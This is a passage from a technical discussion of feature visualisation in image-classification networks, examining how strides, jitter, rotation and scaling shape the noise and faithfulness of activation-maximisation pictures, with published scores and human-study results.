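Standard vision transformers have neither overlapping patches nor max pooling, so they lack two of the mechanisms that make the gradient uneven in convolutional networks. If these mechanisms caused most of the noise, pictures from transformers should be cleaner than pictures from convolutional networks.

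Fel and colleagues found excess high frequencies in a vision transformer's pictures but not in VGG's. Their average covers ten logit images for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, all made with the Fourier parametrisation. LeNet, a small early convolutional network, did not show the excess either. Because VGG and LeNet both subsample repeatedly, these results are evidence against attributing the noise to strides.

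Uneven overlap cannot cause this transformer's noise, but alignment still could, since a pixel's weights depend on where it lies in its patch. If the patches are 16 pixels wide, a common size, the gradient can contain a pattern that repeats every 16 pixels. Such a pattern is a sum of waves with periods of 16, 8, 5.3, 4 and so on down to 2 pixels, and the shorter waves would look like noise.

The spectrum could show whether this happens. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, a pattern that repeats exactly every 16 pixels can contain only 256 of the 50,176 frequencies, or about 0.5%. If the excess energy were concentrated at these frequencies, the patch grid would be the likely cause. If it were spread over all high frequencies, the network would probably be sensitive to fine detail in general. In practice the distinction would be less sharp, because the pattern would vary with what each part of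 the picture shows.

The Fourier method fails on modern networks even with many transformations, which is another clue to the source of the noise. Shifts have to cover 16 positions to cancel a 16-pixel pattern completely, but a smaller range removes most of its fine detail. With eight equally likely positions along one axis, half of the pattern's waves vanish, including those with periods of 8, 4 and 2 pixels. The other waves shorter than 8 pixels keep between 13% and 22% of their strength. Fine noise that persists under such shifts is therefore unlikely to come mainly from a fixed patch grid.

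Strides may still matter in convolutional networks. A vision transformer differs from VGG in much more than subsampling, and Fel and colleagues suspect that depth is the cause. The lack of an excess in VGG is also weak evidence about its raw gradient, because the Fourier parametrisation favours low frequencies and may have hidden a grid.

A closer comparison would visualise the same classes in two versions of one transformer, such as the ordinary XCiT and Michaeli and Soudry's redesign of it. A difference in noise between these two would be easier to attribute to aliasing than a difference between VGG and a transformer, although the redesign changed more than the subsampling.

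### How strong the case for strides is

The best evidence that strides contribute to the noise comes from two experiments by Odena and colleagues that each changed little apart from one factor. One compared a discriminator with and without a stride in its first layer, and the other compared DeepDream with and without a moving image. The gain at the intermediate stages of LowpassAlexNet is also consistent with this explanation. All of these results come from convolutional networks, and the first two rely on visual comparison.

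The success of small shifts is further evidence that strides contribute to the noise. Shifting an image by whole pixels does not blur it, so any noise this prevents must have depended on its exact position. But fully connected layers and single units also make position matter, and the search could fit noise to their fixed weights even in a network that never subsamples.

Shifting the image by multiples of the total stride would separate these possibilities. In AlexNet or VGG-16, a shift of 32 pixels keeps the image's alignment with every sampling grid but moves the image relative to the fully connected layers. Jitter restricted to offsets of 0, 32 and 64 pixels should therefore leave noise from strides intact and disrupt noise that depends on absolute position. Jitter by 0 to 31 pixels would disrupt both. If the two kinds of jitter gave equally clean pictures of a logit, strides could hardly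 be the main cause of the noise.

The evidence that noise comes from the weights covers a wider range of networks. Adversarial training gave clean pictures from a ResNet-50 without any change to its strides. It also made the CLIP pictures in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* less noisy, although the search used random shifts with every version of the model. Those shifts should have weakened any fine grid in all the versions, so the remaining difference probably reflects how sensitive each network is to fine detail, however that detail lines up with the strides.

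Strides are a plausible main cause of the regular, grid-like part of the noise when an older convolutional network receives the image at one fixed position. They explain the noise that remains under jitter, or the noise in transformers, much less convincingly. The effects of the stride and the filter's sensitivity also don't simply add up. In the small example, the stride doubled the gain from stripes that the filter already detected, so removing either the stride or the sensitivity would have reduced the noise.

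An experiment with four runs could measure both effects in one architecture. It would optimise the same channels in an ordinary and an adversarially trained ResNet-50, once with the image fixed and once with shifts of 0 to 31 pixels, without a frequency penalty or the Fourier parametrisation. In the ordinary network, the drop in high-frequency energy from the fixed run to the shifted run would give the share that depends on alignment. The difference between the two shifted runs would show how much of the remaining noise adversarial training removes. Engstrom and colleagues compared ordinary and adversarially trained networks only with the image fixed, which cannot separate the two effects.

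## Measured effects on image quality, activation and human understanding

Mahendran and Vedaldi's two pictures of a tree frog are one of the few comparisons that change only the jitter. Most other studies change the transformations together with the parametrisation or the penalties. For example, Herdt and colleagues' figures for ResNet-50 show the joint effect of jitter and Fourier parametrisation.

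### Pictures with and without jitter

For AlexNet's logits, the quarter-stride rule gives shifts of at most seven pixels. Weakening the fine grid would explain why jitter made the frog's structures crisper. The structures also became larger, possibly because the weights in AlexNet's fully connected layers depend on position. A seven-pixel shift can move a small detail to a place where it no longer raises the logit, while a large shape still overlaps most of its old position.

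This evidence is weak, however, because it covers only one class in one network, and Mahendran and Vedaldi report neither the activation nor any measure of sharpness. Searches that start from random noise can also produce different images even when all their settings match.

In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) used much larger shifts on CaffeNet. They optimised random 227 by 227 pixel regions of a 272 by 272 canvas, which allows 46 offsets per axis. By the formula for averaged waves, 46 equally likely shifts leave at most about 4% of a wave with a period of 2, 4, 8 or 16 pixels, and 22% of one with a period of 32. The pictures were often crisp and detailed, but jitter did not remove unnatural colours or repeated fragments that don't form a coherent whole, such as several ostrich heads without bodies.

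Both faults unsurprisingly remained, since neither depends on the sampling grid. A shift moves colours without changing them, and a picture with five ostrich heads still has five afterwards. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the repetition to the gradient, which strengthens existing heads and starts new ones in the same step.

Wide jitter on a large canvas may encourage repeated objects, because every region that the network might receive has to activate the class. To get a single object, Nguyen and colleagues kept the regions near the centre of the canvas for most of the run and allowed unrestricted jitter only in the last 10 of 490 steps. The resulting pictures had far fewer duplicates, but the method also smoothed the image heavily at first and enlarged the canvas in stages, so the narrower jitter may not be the reason. Pictures made without jitter also had repeated objects, so jitter can't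 be the only cause.

Nguyen and colleagues got much more natural colours when they changed the starting image. They sorted the photographs of a class into ten clusters, averaged 15 photographs from one cluster and started the search from that blurry average, with jitter and total variation as before.

Nguyen and colleagues thought pictures made with total variation alone looked just as good as pictures made with both total variation and jitter, whereas Mahendran and Vedaldi saw a clear benefit from adding jitter to a total-variation penalty. The results may disagree because the two groups used different penalties. Mahendran and Vedaldi used a version that blurs the image, while Nguyen and colleagues used the standard version, which preserves edges better, and applied it as a separate smoothing procedure after every step. If this procedure already removes the fine stripes and keeps the edges,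 jitter can't improve the picture much.

Nguyen and colleagues' experience with Gaussian blur fits this explanation. Blur softens edges, and here they did find that jitter helped sharpen the pictures. When they used jitter and shrank the blur radius during the run, the pictures were as good as those made with total variation. The visible benefit of jitter therefore seems to depend on what else in the method suppresses noise. They judged all these pictures by eye.

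### Scores with and without transformations

Fel and colleagues measured the effects of larger sets of transformations. They visualised class logits of FlexiViT, a vision transformer that accepts different patch sizes, and removed parts of the method one after another. They scored the pictures in three ways.

The plausibility score is the distance between a picture and the nearest photographs of its class, measured in the activations of the network's intermediate layers. Despite the name, a lower score is better. The second score, FID (Fréchet inception distance), compares a whole set of pictures with a set of photographs. Another network, Inception v3, converts each image into a list of features. If μ₁ and μ₂ are the average features of the two sets and Σ₁ and Σ₂ their covariance matrices, then

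FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr( Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½ )

where Tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix. The FID is zero if the two sets have the same averages and covariances. The third score is the size of the logit that the search was meant to maximise.

| Method | Plausibility (lower is better) | FID (lower is better) | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACO, complete | 571.7 | 211.0 | 5.12 |
| MACO without the mask | 617.9 | 208.1 | 5.05 |
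| MACO without mask and crop | 680.1 | 299.2 | 8.18 |
| MACO without mask, crop and noise | 707.3 | 324.5 | 11.7 |
| Fourier parametrisation, with transformations | 673.3 | 259.0 | 3.22 |
| Fourier parametrisation, without transformations | 735.9 | 312.5 | 12.4 |

The mask makes transparent the parts of the finished picture that mattered little during the search. It is not a random transformation, so the second row is the right baseline for judging the crop and the noise.

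Random transformations make the pictures more natural by either measure in both methods, but they also lower the logit. With the Fourier parametrisation, they reduce the FID by 53.5 points and the logit to about a quarter of its original value. In MACO, the crop and noise together reduce the FID by 116.4 points and the logit to less than half. Fel and colleagues describe this as a trade-off and note that images close to natural photographs do not necessarily maximise the logit.

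Some loss of activation follows from the definitions of the two objectives. Let x₀ be the image that maximises f(x), and let x₁ be the one that maximises the average response over random transformations. No image has a higher f than x₀, so f(x₁) can't exceed f(x₀). Real searches stop at local maxima, so the inequality can fail in a single run, but the logit of the unaltered image should generally fall. This fall alone doesn't show that the transformations removed something the network really detects.

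The crop may also lower the logit by changing the scale. During the search, FlexiViT receives only enlarged crops. If Fel and colleagues measured the logit on the whole picture, the network received the same details at a fraction of the size they were optimised for. A fairer comparison would also measure how both pictures respond to random transformations. If the logit of 11.7 fell sharply under a small crop or a little noise while the logit of 5.05 barely changed, the second picture would have lost mainly fragile patterns.

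The logits of ordinary photographs would help too, but the ablation does not include them. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) notes that visualisations usually activate a unit much more strongly than natural images do. A lower logit could therefore mean that the picture produces activations closer to the network's normal range.

Removing the crop from MACO raises the FID by 91.1 points and the logit by 3.1. Removing the noise as well raises the FID by another 25.3 points and the logit by 3.5. The crop accounts for more than three quarters of the improvement in FID but less than half of the loss in activation. This split could be different if the noise were removed first, but Fel and colleagues did not test MACO with the crop and without the noise.

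Without any transformations, MACO has no clear advantage over the Fourier parametrisation. Its plausibility score is slightly better (707.3 against 735.9) and its FID slightly worse (324.5 against 312.5). Fixing every frequency at a natural strength is evidently not enough to make the pictures natural by these measures. MACO leads only when each method uses its own transformations, which are a crop and noise for MACO and ten transformations from Lucid for the Fourier parametrisation. The lead could come from the fixed frequencies, the better choice of transformations or the combination. Running the Fourier parametrisation with MACO's crop and noise, and scoring it in the same way, would help to separate these explanations.

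The scores are not very stable between evaluations. In their main comparison, Fel and colleagues give FlexiViT plausibility scores of 1,473 for MACO and 1,815 for the Fourier parametrisation, more than twice the values in the ablation. The FIDs are 230.7 and 250.3 in the main comparison and 211.0 and 259.0 in the ablation, so the FID of the same method can differ by about 20 points between evaluations. The crop changes the FID by much more than that, but the noise changes it by only a little more.

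The main comparison also includes a version that optimises pixels directly, with the same ten transformations as the Fourier version. This shows what the parametrisation adds when the transformations stay the same:

| Network | Plausibility, pixels | Plausibility, Fourier | FID, pixels | FID, Fourier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlexiViT | 1,866 | 1,815 | 247.1 | 250.3 |
| ViT | 1,920 | 1,817 | 268.6 | 257.8 |
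| ResNetV2 | 1,933 | 1,837 | 346.4 | 318.2 |

The Fourier parametrisation improves plausibility by 3% to 5%. It improves the FID for two networks but slightly worsens it for FlexiViT. For FlexiViT, adding the ten transformations changed the FID far more than changing the parametrisation. The Fourier method gives poor pictures on these modern networks anyway, so this result does not show that the parametrisation matters little in general.

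Another test is more relevant to whether the pictures contain noise that only one network responds to. Fel and colleagues ran the finished pictures through six other classifiers and counted how often they predicted the intended class. Depending on the classifier and on the network that had produced the pictures, the rates ranged from 48% to 97% for MACO and from 20% to 64% for the Fourier method. With 1,000 classes, even 20% is far above chance, so the Fourier pictures contain much that other networks also recognise. The published rates do not cover runs without transformations, so they cannot show whether robustness to crops or shifts makes a picture less specific to one network.

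None of these scores measures whether a picture is faithful to the network. If a class logit depended partly on an unnatural texture, an accurate visualisation would include that texture, which would worsen its FID. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that a visualisation may have to depart from the frequencies of natural images to reveal spurious features, and that realistic images don't necessarily explain the network well.

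### What people can predict from the pictures

One way to test whether a picture explains a unit is to ask people to predict the unit's behaviour from it, but earlier human tests asked only for an opinion. Mahendran and Vedaldi showed 13 people pairs of reconstructed photographs and asked which content was easier to understand. The reconstructions came from four layers of AlexNet, with no, weak or strong penalties on the image. People preferred some penalty to none at every layer, and strong penalties at the deepest. The experiment varied only the weight of the penalties relative to the match with the photograph, and changing this weight does not switch off jitter. If all the reconstructions used jitter, as the general settings suggest, jitter did not make the penalties unnecessary.

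Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2021), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested whether people could use reference images to predict a channel's activation. Participants saw reference images that activate a channel strongly and others that activate it weakly, then chose which of two new photographs also activates it strongly. The reference images were either visualisations made with the method of Olah and colleagues or natural photographs. One of the two new photographs produced an extremely high activation and the other an extremely low one, which made the task easier than predicting the response to an arbitrary image.

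Participants chose correctly in 82% of trials with synthetic reference images, against 50% for guessing. An earlier workshop paper on the experiment, *Natural Images Are More Informative for Interpreting CNN Activations* (2020), reports 92% for photographs. If participants either knew the answer or guessed, they knew it in 64% of trials with synthetic images and 84% with photographs. With only one synthetic image, accuracy fell to 65%, which on the same assumption means they knew the answer in 30% of trials. A single photograph again helped more. Borowski and colleagues found the advantage of photographs in most layers, among both experts and lay people, and for both hand-picked and randomly chosen channels. Participants were also faster and more confident with photographs.

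The experiment used visualisations made with the full method of Olah and colleagues, so the 82% is a result for that method as a whole. It shows that the pictures contain information about a channel, but not whether the transformations add to that information or only make the pictures nicer to look at.

People can choose between two unrelated photographs without knowing which part of an image causes the response. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), Zimmermann and colleagues tested for this knowledge by showing participants two copies of the same photograph, each with a square covering a different part, and asking them to predict which copy activates the unit more. According to Geirhos and colleagues, natural images again helped people more than visualisations did.

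Fel and colleagues adapted this task to compare MACO with the method of Olah and colleagues. They recruited 191 people online and excluded 17 who scored significantly below chance. The remaining 174 each completed 57 trials, one per combination of 19 classes and three networks (VGG16, ResNet50 and ViT). Participants in the four groups saw visualisations made with Olah and colleagues' method, MACO visualisations with the mask, MACO visualisations without it, or no visualisations.

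A pilot with 42 people showed why the group without visualisations is necessary. As in the original task, one square covered the part of the photograph that mattered most to the unit and the other covered the part that mattered least, which was often background. People who had seen no visualisations still chose correctly in 83% of trials. For the main experiment, Fel and colleagues moved the second square onto another object or a different part of the same object.

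The results are differences in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of a correct answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. Compared with no visualisations, MACO raised the log-odds by 0.69 with the mask and by 0.92 without it. MACO with the mask was 0.43 above the older method, so the older method was 0.26 above no visualisations. For example, a person who would be right in 60% of trials without visualisations would be right in about 66% with the older method, 75% with masked MACO and 79% with unmasked MACO.

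Fel and colleagues found no significant difference between the older method and no visualisations, and concluded that the method does not help people understand deeper models. The data support a weaker conclusion, because a small benefit remains quite possible. The difference was 0.26, which is probably about two standard errors, since the standard errors they give for other comparisons are 0.13. A difference of that size can miss significance after correction for several comparisons. Their statistical model also assumes that each kind of picture helps equally with all three networks. A model without this assumption fitted almost equally well, so the analysis gives little support to a claim about deeper networks in particular.

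Like the others, this experiment does not isolate the effect of transformations. MACO and the older method represent the image differently and apply different transformations, and no group saw pictures made without transformations. Either difference could explain why people made better predictions with MACO. Testing another group with MACO pictures made without the crop and noise would show whether these transformations, which improve FID, also help people understand the network.

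### How the network processes a visualisation

Geirhos and colleagues compared how a network responds to visualisations and to photographs in every layer, using an unmodified Inception-V1 (another name for GoogLeNet). They reasoned that a picture that explains how the network recognises cats should activate the same units as photographs of cats. To test this, they made ten visualisations for each of ten ImageNet classes and recorded the activations in each layer. As a measure of similarity they used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two images rank all the values in a layer in the same order and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated. They then rescaled the result:

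score = (v − d) / (s − d)

Here v is the average correlation between visualisations and photographs of the same class, s is the average between two photographs of the same class, and d is the average between photographs of different classes. A visualisation of a cat scores 1 if it resembles cat photographs as much as they resemble one another, and 0 if it resembles them no more than photographs of other classes do.

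The score stayed near 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers and rose in the last third. Two other similarity measures gave the same result. To check whether any unfamiliar image would score as low, Geirhos and colleagues repeated the baselines with two further sets of photographs, one of which, NINCO, contains no ImageNet classes. Photographs of the same class in these sets still produced more similar activations than visualisations and photographs did, except in the last few layers.

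Geirhos and colleagues conclude that visualisations do not explain how the network processes natural images. The low scores in early layers are weaker evidence for this than they may seem, because in those layers two photographs of the same class may be hardly more alike than photographs of different classes. The denominator s − d is then small, so small changes in v change the score a lot. They excluded only the layers where s − d was below 0.01.

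The comparison also depends on position. The largest layer has 802,816 values (64 channels at 112 by 112 positions), and the correlation compares them one by one. A visualisation with the right features in different places would get a low score. Photographs also vary in layout, but they usually show one main object, whereas visualisations often fill the image with copies. Averaging each channel over all positions before computing the correlation would show how much of the difference is due to layout.

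The paper describes one method for making its visualisations, which applies the Lucent library's standard transformations and then crops to the centre. The scores therefore show that these random transformations do not make a network process a visualisation as it does a photograph, but not whether the match would be worse without them. Running the same test on pictures made with no transformations, with jitter alone and with the full set would answer this. If jitter removes noise that is foreign to photographs, the score should rise first in the early layers, which respond to fine detail.

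Geirhos and colleagues suggest that this difference in processing might explain why photographs help people more than visualisations do. The evidence for this is indirect, because their visualisations targeted the last layer, while Borowski and colleagues tested intermediate layers.

They also looked for a direct link between the optimisation and human understanding. They used experimental scores from Zimmermann and others for how well people could interpret each of 84 units in Inception-V1. For each unit, they started from photographs that activated it strongly, optimised them further and measured the angle between successive gradients. Units with smaller angles at the beginning of the run tended to be easier for people to interpret (rank correlation −0.36, p = 0.001). The relationship was weaker over all 512 steps, and they did not find one for a second measure, the distance of the whole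 path from a straight line.

Geirhos and colleagues interpret the angle as a sign of how close to linear a unit is, and call the result preliminary. Random transformations may also affect the angle. If the runs used the standard transformations, the network received a differently altered image at every step, so the gradient could change direction even if the picture itself had hardly changed. A small angle would then partly indicate that a unit's gradient moves with the image under small shifts and rotations. Measuring the angles again without transformations would show whether the units that people find easy to interpret are those closer to linear or those whose gradients move with the image.

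## What transformations can hide or change about a unit

None of the experiments with people compared pictures made with and without random transformations, so it is unknown whether transformations change what a viewer concludes about a unit. The mathematics suggests that they could. Shifts can hide where in its receptive field a unit responds to a pattern, and they can weaken fine detail. Rotation can obscure the angle the unit responds to, and scaling can obscure the size. Any of these transformations can also affect which of a unit's several facets the picture shows. They also suppress unnatural patterns that excite the unit only in one exact form, and researchers disagree about whether losing those patterns makes the picture more or less faithful.

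### Position and fine detail

A linear unit at a fixed position might have a long filter of stripes that repeat every 6 pixels. Its gradient is the filter itself, and jitter replaces this gradient with the average of shifted copies. Shifts of up to m pixels either way give T = 2m + 1 copies, and the formula for averaged waves gives the share of the gradient that remains. For comparison, the table includes a second unit whose stripes repeat every 24 pixels. A minus sign means that averaging swaps the light and dark stripes.

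| Shift, either way | Stripes 6 pixels apart | Stripes 24 pixels apart |
|---|---|---|
| 1 pixel | 67% | 98% |
| 4 pixels | −22% | 79% |
| 16 pixels | −6% | −21% |

With shifts of up to 4 pixels, the nine copies contribute −0.5, −1, −0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5, −0.5, −1 and −0.5 at the centre of a bright stripe, which add up to −2. On average, the search therefore puts dark stripes where the filter has positive weights. The picture's stripes have the right spacing and angle, so someone who looks only at the picture cannot notice that it lowers the unit's response when the network receives it unshifted.

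In a real run, chance also affects the position of the stripes. After 100 steps with shifts of up to 16 pixels, the average effect is about 6 steps' worth of reversed stripes, and the random remainder is about 10 steps' worth. A reader can then infer almost nothing about the unit from the position of the stripes.

Jitter also changes the balance between coarse and fine detail. If a linear unit responds equally to coarse and fine stripes, jitter of up to 4 pixels leaves the coarse stripes 3.5 times as strong as the fine ones.

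If a ReLU follows the filter, the search keeps strengthening an extended grating even with wide jitter, though at about a third of the normal rate. The grating's stripes cover the unit's receptive field after every shift. In six successive positions, the unit's response is 1, 0.5, 0, 0, 0 and 0.5 times its peak, an average of one third. Over a continuous cycle, the average is 1/π, or 32%. The ReLU blocks the gradient wherever the linear response would be negative, so nothing cancels the positive contributions.

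With jitter, optimisation strengthens stripes wherever they happen to be, because a grating that starts two pixels further to the right produces the same average response and grows just as fast. The picture of a rectified unit therefore still shows the spacing and angle of the stripes the unit responds to most strongly, but not their position.

### Strong jitter and the centre unit of ResNet18

Losing position causes practical problems when a researcher needs the activation as well as the picture. Longon (2025), in *Naturally Computed Scale Invariance in the Residual Stream of ResNet18*, looked for channels that respond to the same feature at different sizes. ResNet18 is a small residual network, in which each block adds its input to the output of its main branch. Longon suspected that some channels represent a small version of a feature in the block's input and a larger version in its main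 branch, so the sum responds to both.

To test this, he visualised the centre unit of each channel at the input, at the end of the main branch and after the sum. A channel counted as scale-invariant only if the summed output responded about equally to the first two pictures:

2/3 < Post(x_In) / Post(x_Pre) < 3/2

Here x_In and x_Pre are the pictures for the input and the main branch, and Post is the summed output's response. A second condition required that doubling the size of x_In increase the main branch's response. Both conditions depend on activation values. If jitter halved the response to only one of the pictures, a ratio of 1 would become 0.5 or 2 and the channel would fail the test.

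Longon followed the recipe of *Feature Visualization* except for the jitter. He found that with strong jitter, the final picture did not reliably activate the centre unit strongly. He therefore omitted jitter in the early blocks, limited it to 4 pixels in the middle ones and kept the default of 16 pixels elsewhere. Wherever he used jitter, he also applied a second shift half as large. He writes that this sacrificed some interpretability for more accurate activations.

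The receptive fields help explain why the early blocks were the difficult ones. The table gives the largest receptive field in each block, calculated with the formula of Araujo, Norris and Sim. The two default shifts together span 24 pixels. The last column gives the smallest span that covers every alignment with the sampling grid, one pixel less than the total stride.

| Block | Receptive field | Jitter Longon used | Default span, share of field | Span for all alignments, share of field |
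|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 43 pixels | none | 56% | 7% |
| 2.0 | 67 pixels | none | 36% | 10% |
| 2.1 | 99 pixels | 4 pixels (main branch) | 24% | 7% |
| 3.0 | 147 pixels | 4 pixels | 16% | 10% |
| 3.1 | 211 pixels | 16 pixels | 11% | 7% |

The default jitter moves the image across about half the width of the receptive field in block 1.1, but only about a tenth of it in block 3.1. In every block, jitter across only 7% to 10% of the field is enough to cover all the alignments. A small jitter in the early blocks might therefore have suppressed the grid pattern without lowering the activation much, but Longon does not report activations for different settings.

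### Which facet appears

If a unit responds to several kinds of image, random transformations can change which one the search finds. Suppose one kind produces a response of 10 that falls to an average of 4 under random rotation, while another produces a response of 8 that falls only to 7. A search for the strongest response would favour the first kind without rotation and the second with it. Either resulting picture would show something the unit responds to, but would leave out the other kind of image.

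Some units have very different facets. *Feature Visualization* describes one in GoogLeNet that responds to two types of animal faces and to car bodies.

The clearest reported change of this kind comes from a network that generates images. Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026), in *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, visualised features in Stable Diffusion 1.5, which starts from noise and removes it step by step. The model does this in a compressed form of the image called a latent, and a decoder turns the result into pixels. They optimised the latent and applied the random transformations to it. They tested four strengths:

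| Level | Jitter (latent positions) | Rotation | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | none | none |
| 1 | 1 | 5° | 1.1 |
| 2 | 8 | 15° | 1.2 |
| 3 | 16 | 45° | 1.8 |

A shift of 16 latent positions moves the image by a quarter of its width, because the latent is only 64 positions wide at the model's usual output size of 512 pixels.

They compared the levels by eye on six raw channels of one layer and six features that a sparse autoencoder had extracted from the same layer. For most raw channels, level 1 looked best. Level 0 left dense, repeating artefacts, and levels 2 and 3 washed out the structure. One channel showed hills and trees at level 1 but only abstract colour at level 3. Some autoencoder features looked best at level 0 or 1, and others at level 2 or 3.

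With weak transformations, the picture of feature 14 was a muddy texture that looked a little like a crowd. Stronger transformations produced clear cable-like structures, which also appeared in the dataset images that activated the feature.

Szokalski and Modrzejewski suggest that the transformations helped the search escape an uninterpretable local maximum. A texture that activates the feature only in one exact arrangement is a peak of f(x), but it may not be a peak of the average over transformed copies, so the search can continue towards an image with a higher average. They also write that the transformations revealed a more meaningful facet, which fits a different explanation, that feature 14 responds to both kinds of image and the transformations favour cables.

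Their other experiments somewhat support the idea of an escape. The same cables appeared when they left the transformations at one setting and penalised latent values outside the range the decoder normally receives. A penalty that kept the latent's mean and variance near their usual values also produced them. Neither penalty moves or rotates anything, so tolerance to rotation cannot be the only reason the search arrived at cables. The muddy texture may have been a poor stopping point that several changes to the search could avoid.

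However, the penalties also change which images score well, so all three methods could favour the same facet. The match with dataset images supports the "cables" interpretation but doesn't rule out the texture. The label "cables" is also a judgement by eye, since the dataset image Szokalski and Modrzejewski print for this feature came from a prompt for a butterfly in the pointillist style.

Two measurements could help decide between the explanations. If the cables activate feature 14 much more strongly than the muddy texture does when neither image is transformed, the search probably escaped a poor maximum. If the two activations are similar, and dataset images with crowd-like textures also activate the feature, the transformations probably selected a facet. Szokalski and Modrzejewski do not report these activations.

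### Orientation and size

Whether rotation distorts a picture depends on how narrowly the unit responds to one angle. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) measured this in *Curve Detectors* for ten units in an early layer of GoogLeNet that respond to curves. Each unit's activation follows a bell shape around its preferred orientation, and together the ten cover almost all orientations. For the unit they studied most closely, values before the ReLU were near zero for curves about 45 degrees away from the preferred angle and strongly negative for curves further away.

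One can use this to estimate how much different rotation ranges matter. Suppose the bell shape is a normal curve with a standard deviation of 15 or 20 degrees, so that the response at 45 degrees falls to 1% or 8% of its peak. If the search rotates the best curve at random, the average response, as a percentage of the peak, is:

| Rotation, either way | Standard deviation 15° | Standard deviation 20° |
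|---|---|---|
| 5° | 98 | 99 |
| 15° | 86 | 91 |
| 45° | 42 | 54 |

The 5-degree rotation range in *Feature Visualization* should hardly affect a picture of a curve detector. The 45-degree range cuts the detector's response by about half, which strongly pushes the search towards a different image.

Cammarata and colleagues drew artificial curves of many sizes and angles and found that curve-detecting units accept a wider range of orientations when the curve bends more sharply. A tight curve contains more directions than a nearly straight one. A search with strong rotation would therefore favour tighter curves, and a viewer might conclude that the unit responds to smaller circles than it really does.

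A feature in Szokalski and Modrzejewski's tests also fits this account. Its pictures showed diagonal strokes, and they preferred the pictures made with weak transformations or none. A rotation of 45 degrees turns a diagonal stroke into a horizontal or vertical one, so strong rotation works against the diagonal orientation. But this is one feature, and jitter and scale increased along with the rotation.

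Scaling by 5% should rarely change the apparent size of a feature much. Curve detectors respond to a wide range of radii, and Longon's scale-invariant channels respond to a feature at two sizes that can differ about twofold. He found 46 such channels in block 3.1, about 18% of the block. A single picture for one of these channels usually shows the feature at one size, and small random changes of scale do not reveal that the channel also responds to another.

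Random rotation probably also hides how sensitive a unit is to small changes in a curve. Using the drawn curves, Cammarata and colleagues found that barely perceptible changes in orientation or curvature could move a unit's activation by several standard deviations. They take this as a sign that curve detectors are fragile, and report the same problem in simpler edge detectors in the network's second layer. A search that rotates the image at every step averages over these sudden changes, so it produces a clean curve with no indication that a tiny change could greatly weaken the response.

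### Imposed robustness and the unit's own invariance

If a picture made with random shifts keeps a high response when it is moved, the unit may tolerate movement, or the search may have found the best compromise across positions for a unit that is sensitive to them. The finished picture can look similar in both cases.

Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018), in *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks*, developed a way to find which changes to an image have little effect on a unit's response. They start from two types of cell in the visual cortex. A simple cell behaves roughly like a striped filter followed by a ReLU, so it responds only when the stripes are in the right position. A complex cell responds to the same stripes in any position. In the standard model, it adds the squared responses of two filters whose stripes are a quarter of a cycle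 apart, and because cos² φ + sin² φ = 1, the total stays the same as the stripes shift.

Under wide jitter, an extended grating gives the simple cell an average response of 32% of its peak and the complex cell 100%. The search produces stripes for both, so the picture alone is not enough to distinguish them. Omitting the jitter does not solve the problem, because a realistic complex cell responds slightly more strongly to one position than to the others, and activation maximisation tends to return that position every time.

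Cadena and colleagues therefore optimise a batch of images together. Their objective is

sum of responses + α · sum of log P(xᵢ) + λ · smallest distance between any two images

where P is the probability of an image under a model trained on natural images, and the distance compares activations in the previous layer. They increase λ for as long as the average response stays above 90% of its maximum. The batch then shows how much the image can change while the unit still responds strongly.

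The choice of distance affects which variations the pictures can reveal. *Feature Visualization* also rewards a batch of pictures for differing, but it compares how often pairs of channels are active together, summed over all positions. Moving a pattern hardly changes this sum, so the method gives little reward for showing the same pattern in several places. Cadena and colleagues compare activations position by position, so their method can reveal tolerance to movement.

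Some units in VGG-19 respond to a texture, such as a dark grid, wherever its lines fall. Others respond to a shape in a particular place. One detects a circle in the lower half of its receptive field and tolerates changes in the circle's size and colour but not its position. Units in a network with random weights tolerated much less variation, so training must have produced most of this tolerance.

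Their test for texture units closely resembles strong jitter. For each unit, they optimised an image twice as wide as the receptive field to maximise the unit's average activation across all crops of the image. They then divided this average by the unit's average response to the batch of diverse images. The ratio was high for texture units and much lower for shape units.

Maximising a unit's response across all crops of an image can hide the shape it responds to. One unit responded to a circular pattern in the upper right of its receptive field, with rays pointing to the lower left. When Cadena and colleagues did this, the circle disappeared and the image became a field of slanted edges. They note that maximising a whole channel is similar and often hides shapes too. So although jitter kept channel pictures sharp in the earlier result, the channel objective may have already lost the arrangement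 of the shape before jitter was added.

Ordinary settings can come close to this extreme in early layers. Most of the examples come from a VGG-19 layer whose receptive field is 24 pixels wide. The two shifts in the 2017 recipe also span 24 pixels, so using them on a single unit in that layer would require the pattern to work across the same range of positions as in the test.

Cadena and colleagues found almost no units in the early layers of ResNet-50 that tolerated arbitrary shifts, so strong jitter should distort pictures of single units in those layers more often than in VGG-19. This agrees with Longon's decision to omit jitter in the early blocks of ResNet18, a smaller network of the same family.

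Geometric transformations also reveal little about what other changes a unit tolerates. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) describes a search for images whose representations at an earlier stage of processing differ as much as possible from that of a reference image, while the unit's activation stays the same. In convolutional networks, the search found images that differed more from the reference, pixel by pixel, than shifted, rotated or rescaled copies did, yet preserved the unit's response better. An image that still activates a unit after a 5-degree rotation therefore shows only a small part of the variation the unit may tolerate.

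### Is the unregularised picture the faithful one?

These distortions suggest that the noisy picture from an unconstrained search may be the most accurate one. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) make the strongest case for this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, where they argue that networks learn patterns that people cannot interpret but that do help to classify photographs. If so, regularisers that produce recognisable pictures hide part of what the network uses.

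They define a feature as a function f that assigns a number to an image. For two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, it is useful if it correlates with the label:

E [ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robustly useful if some correlation remains after an adversary has made the worst permitted change δ to each image:

E [ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

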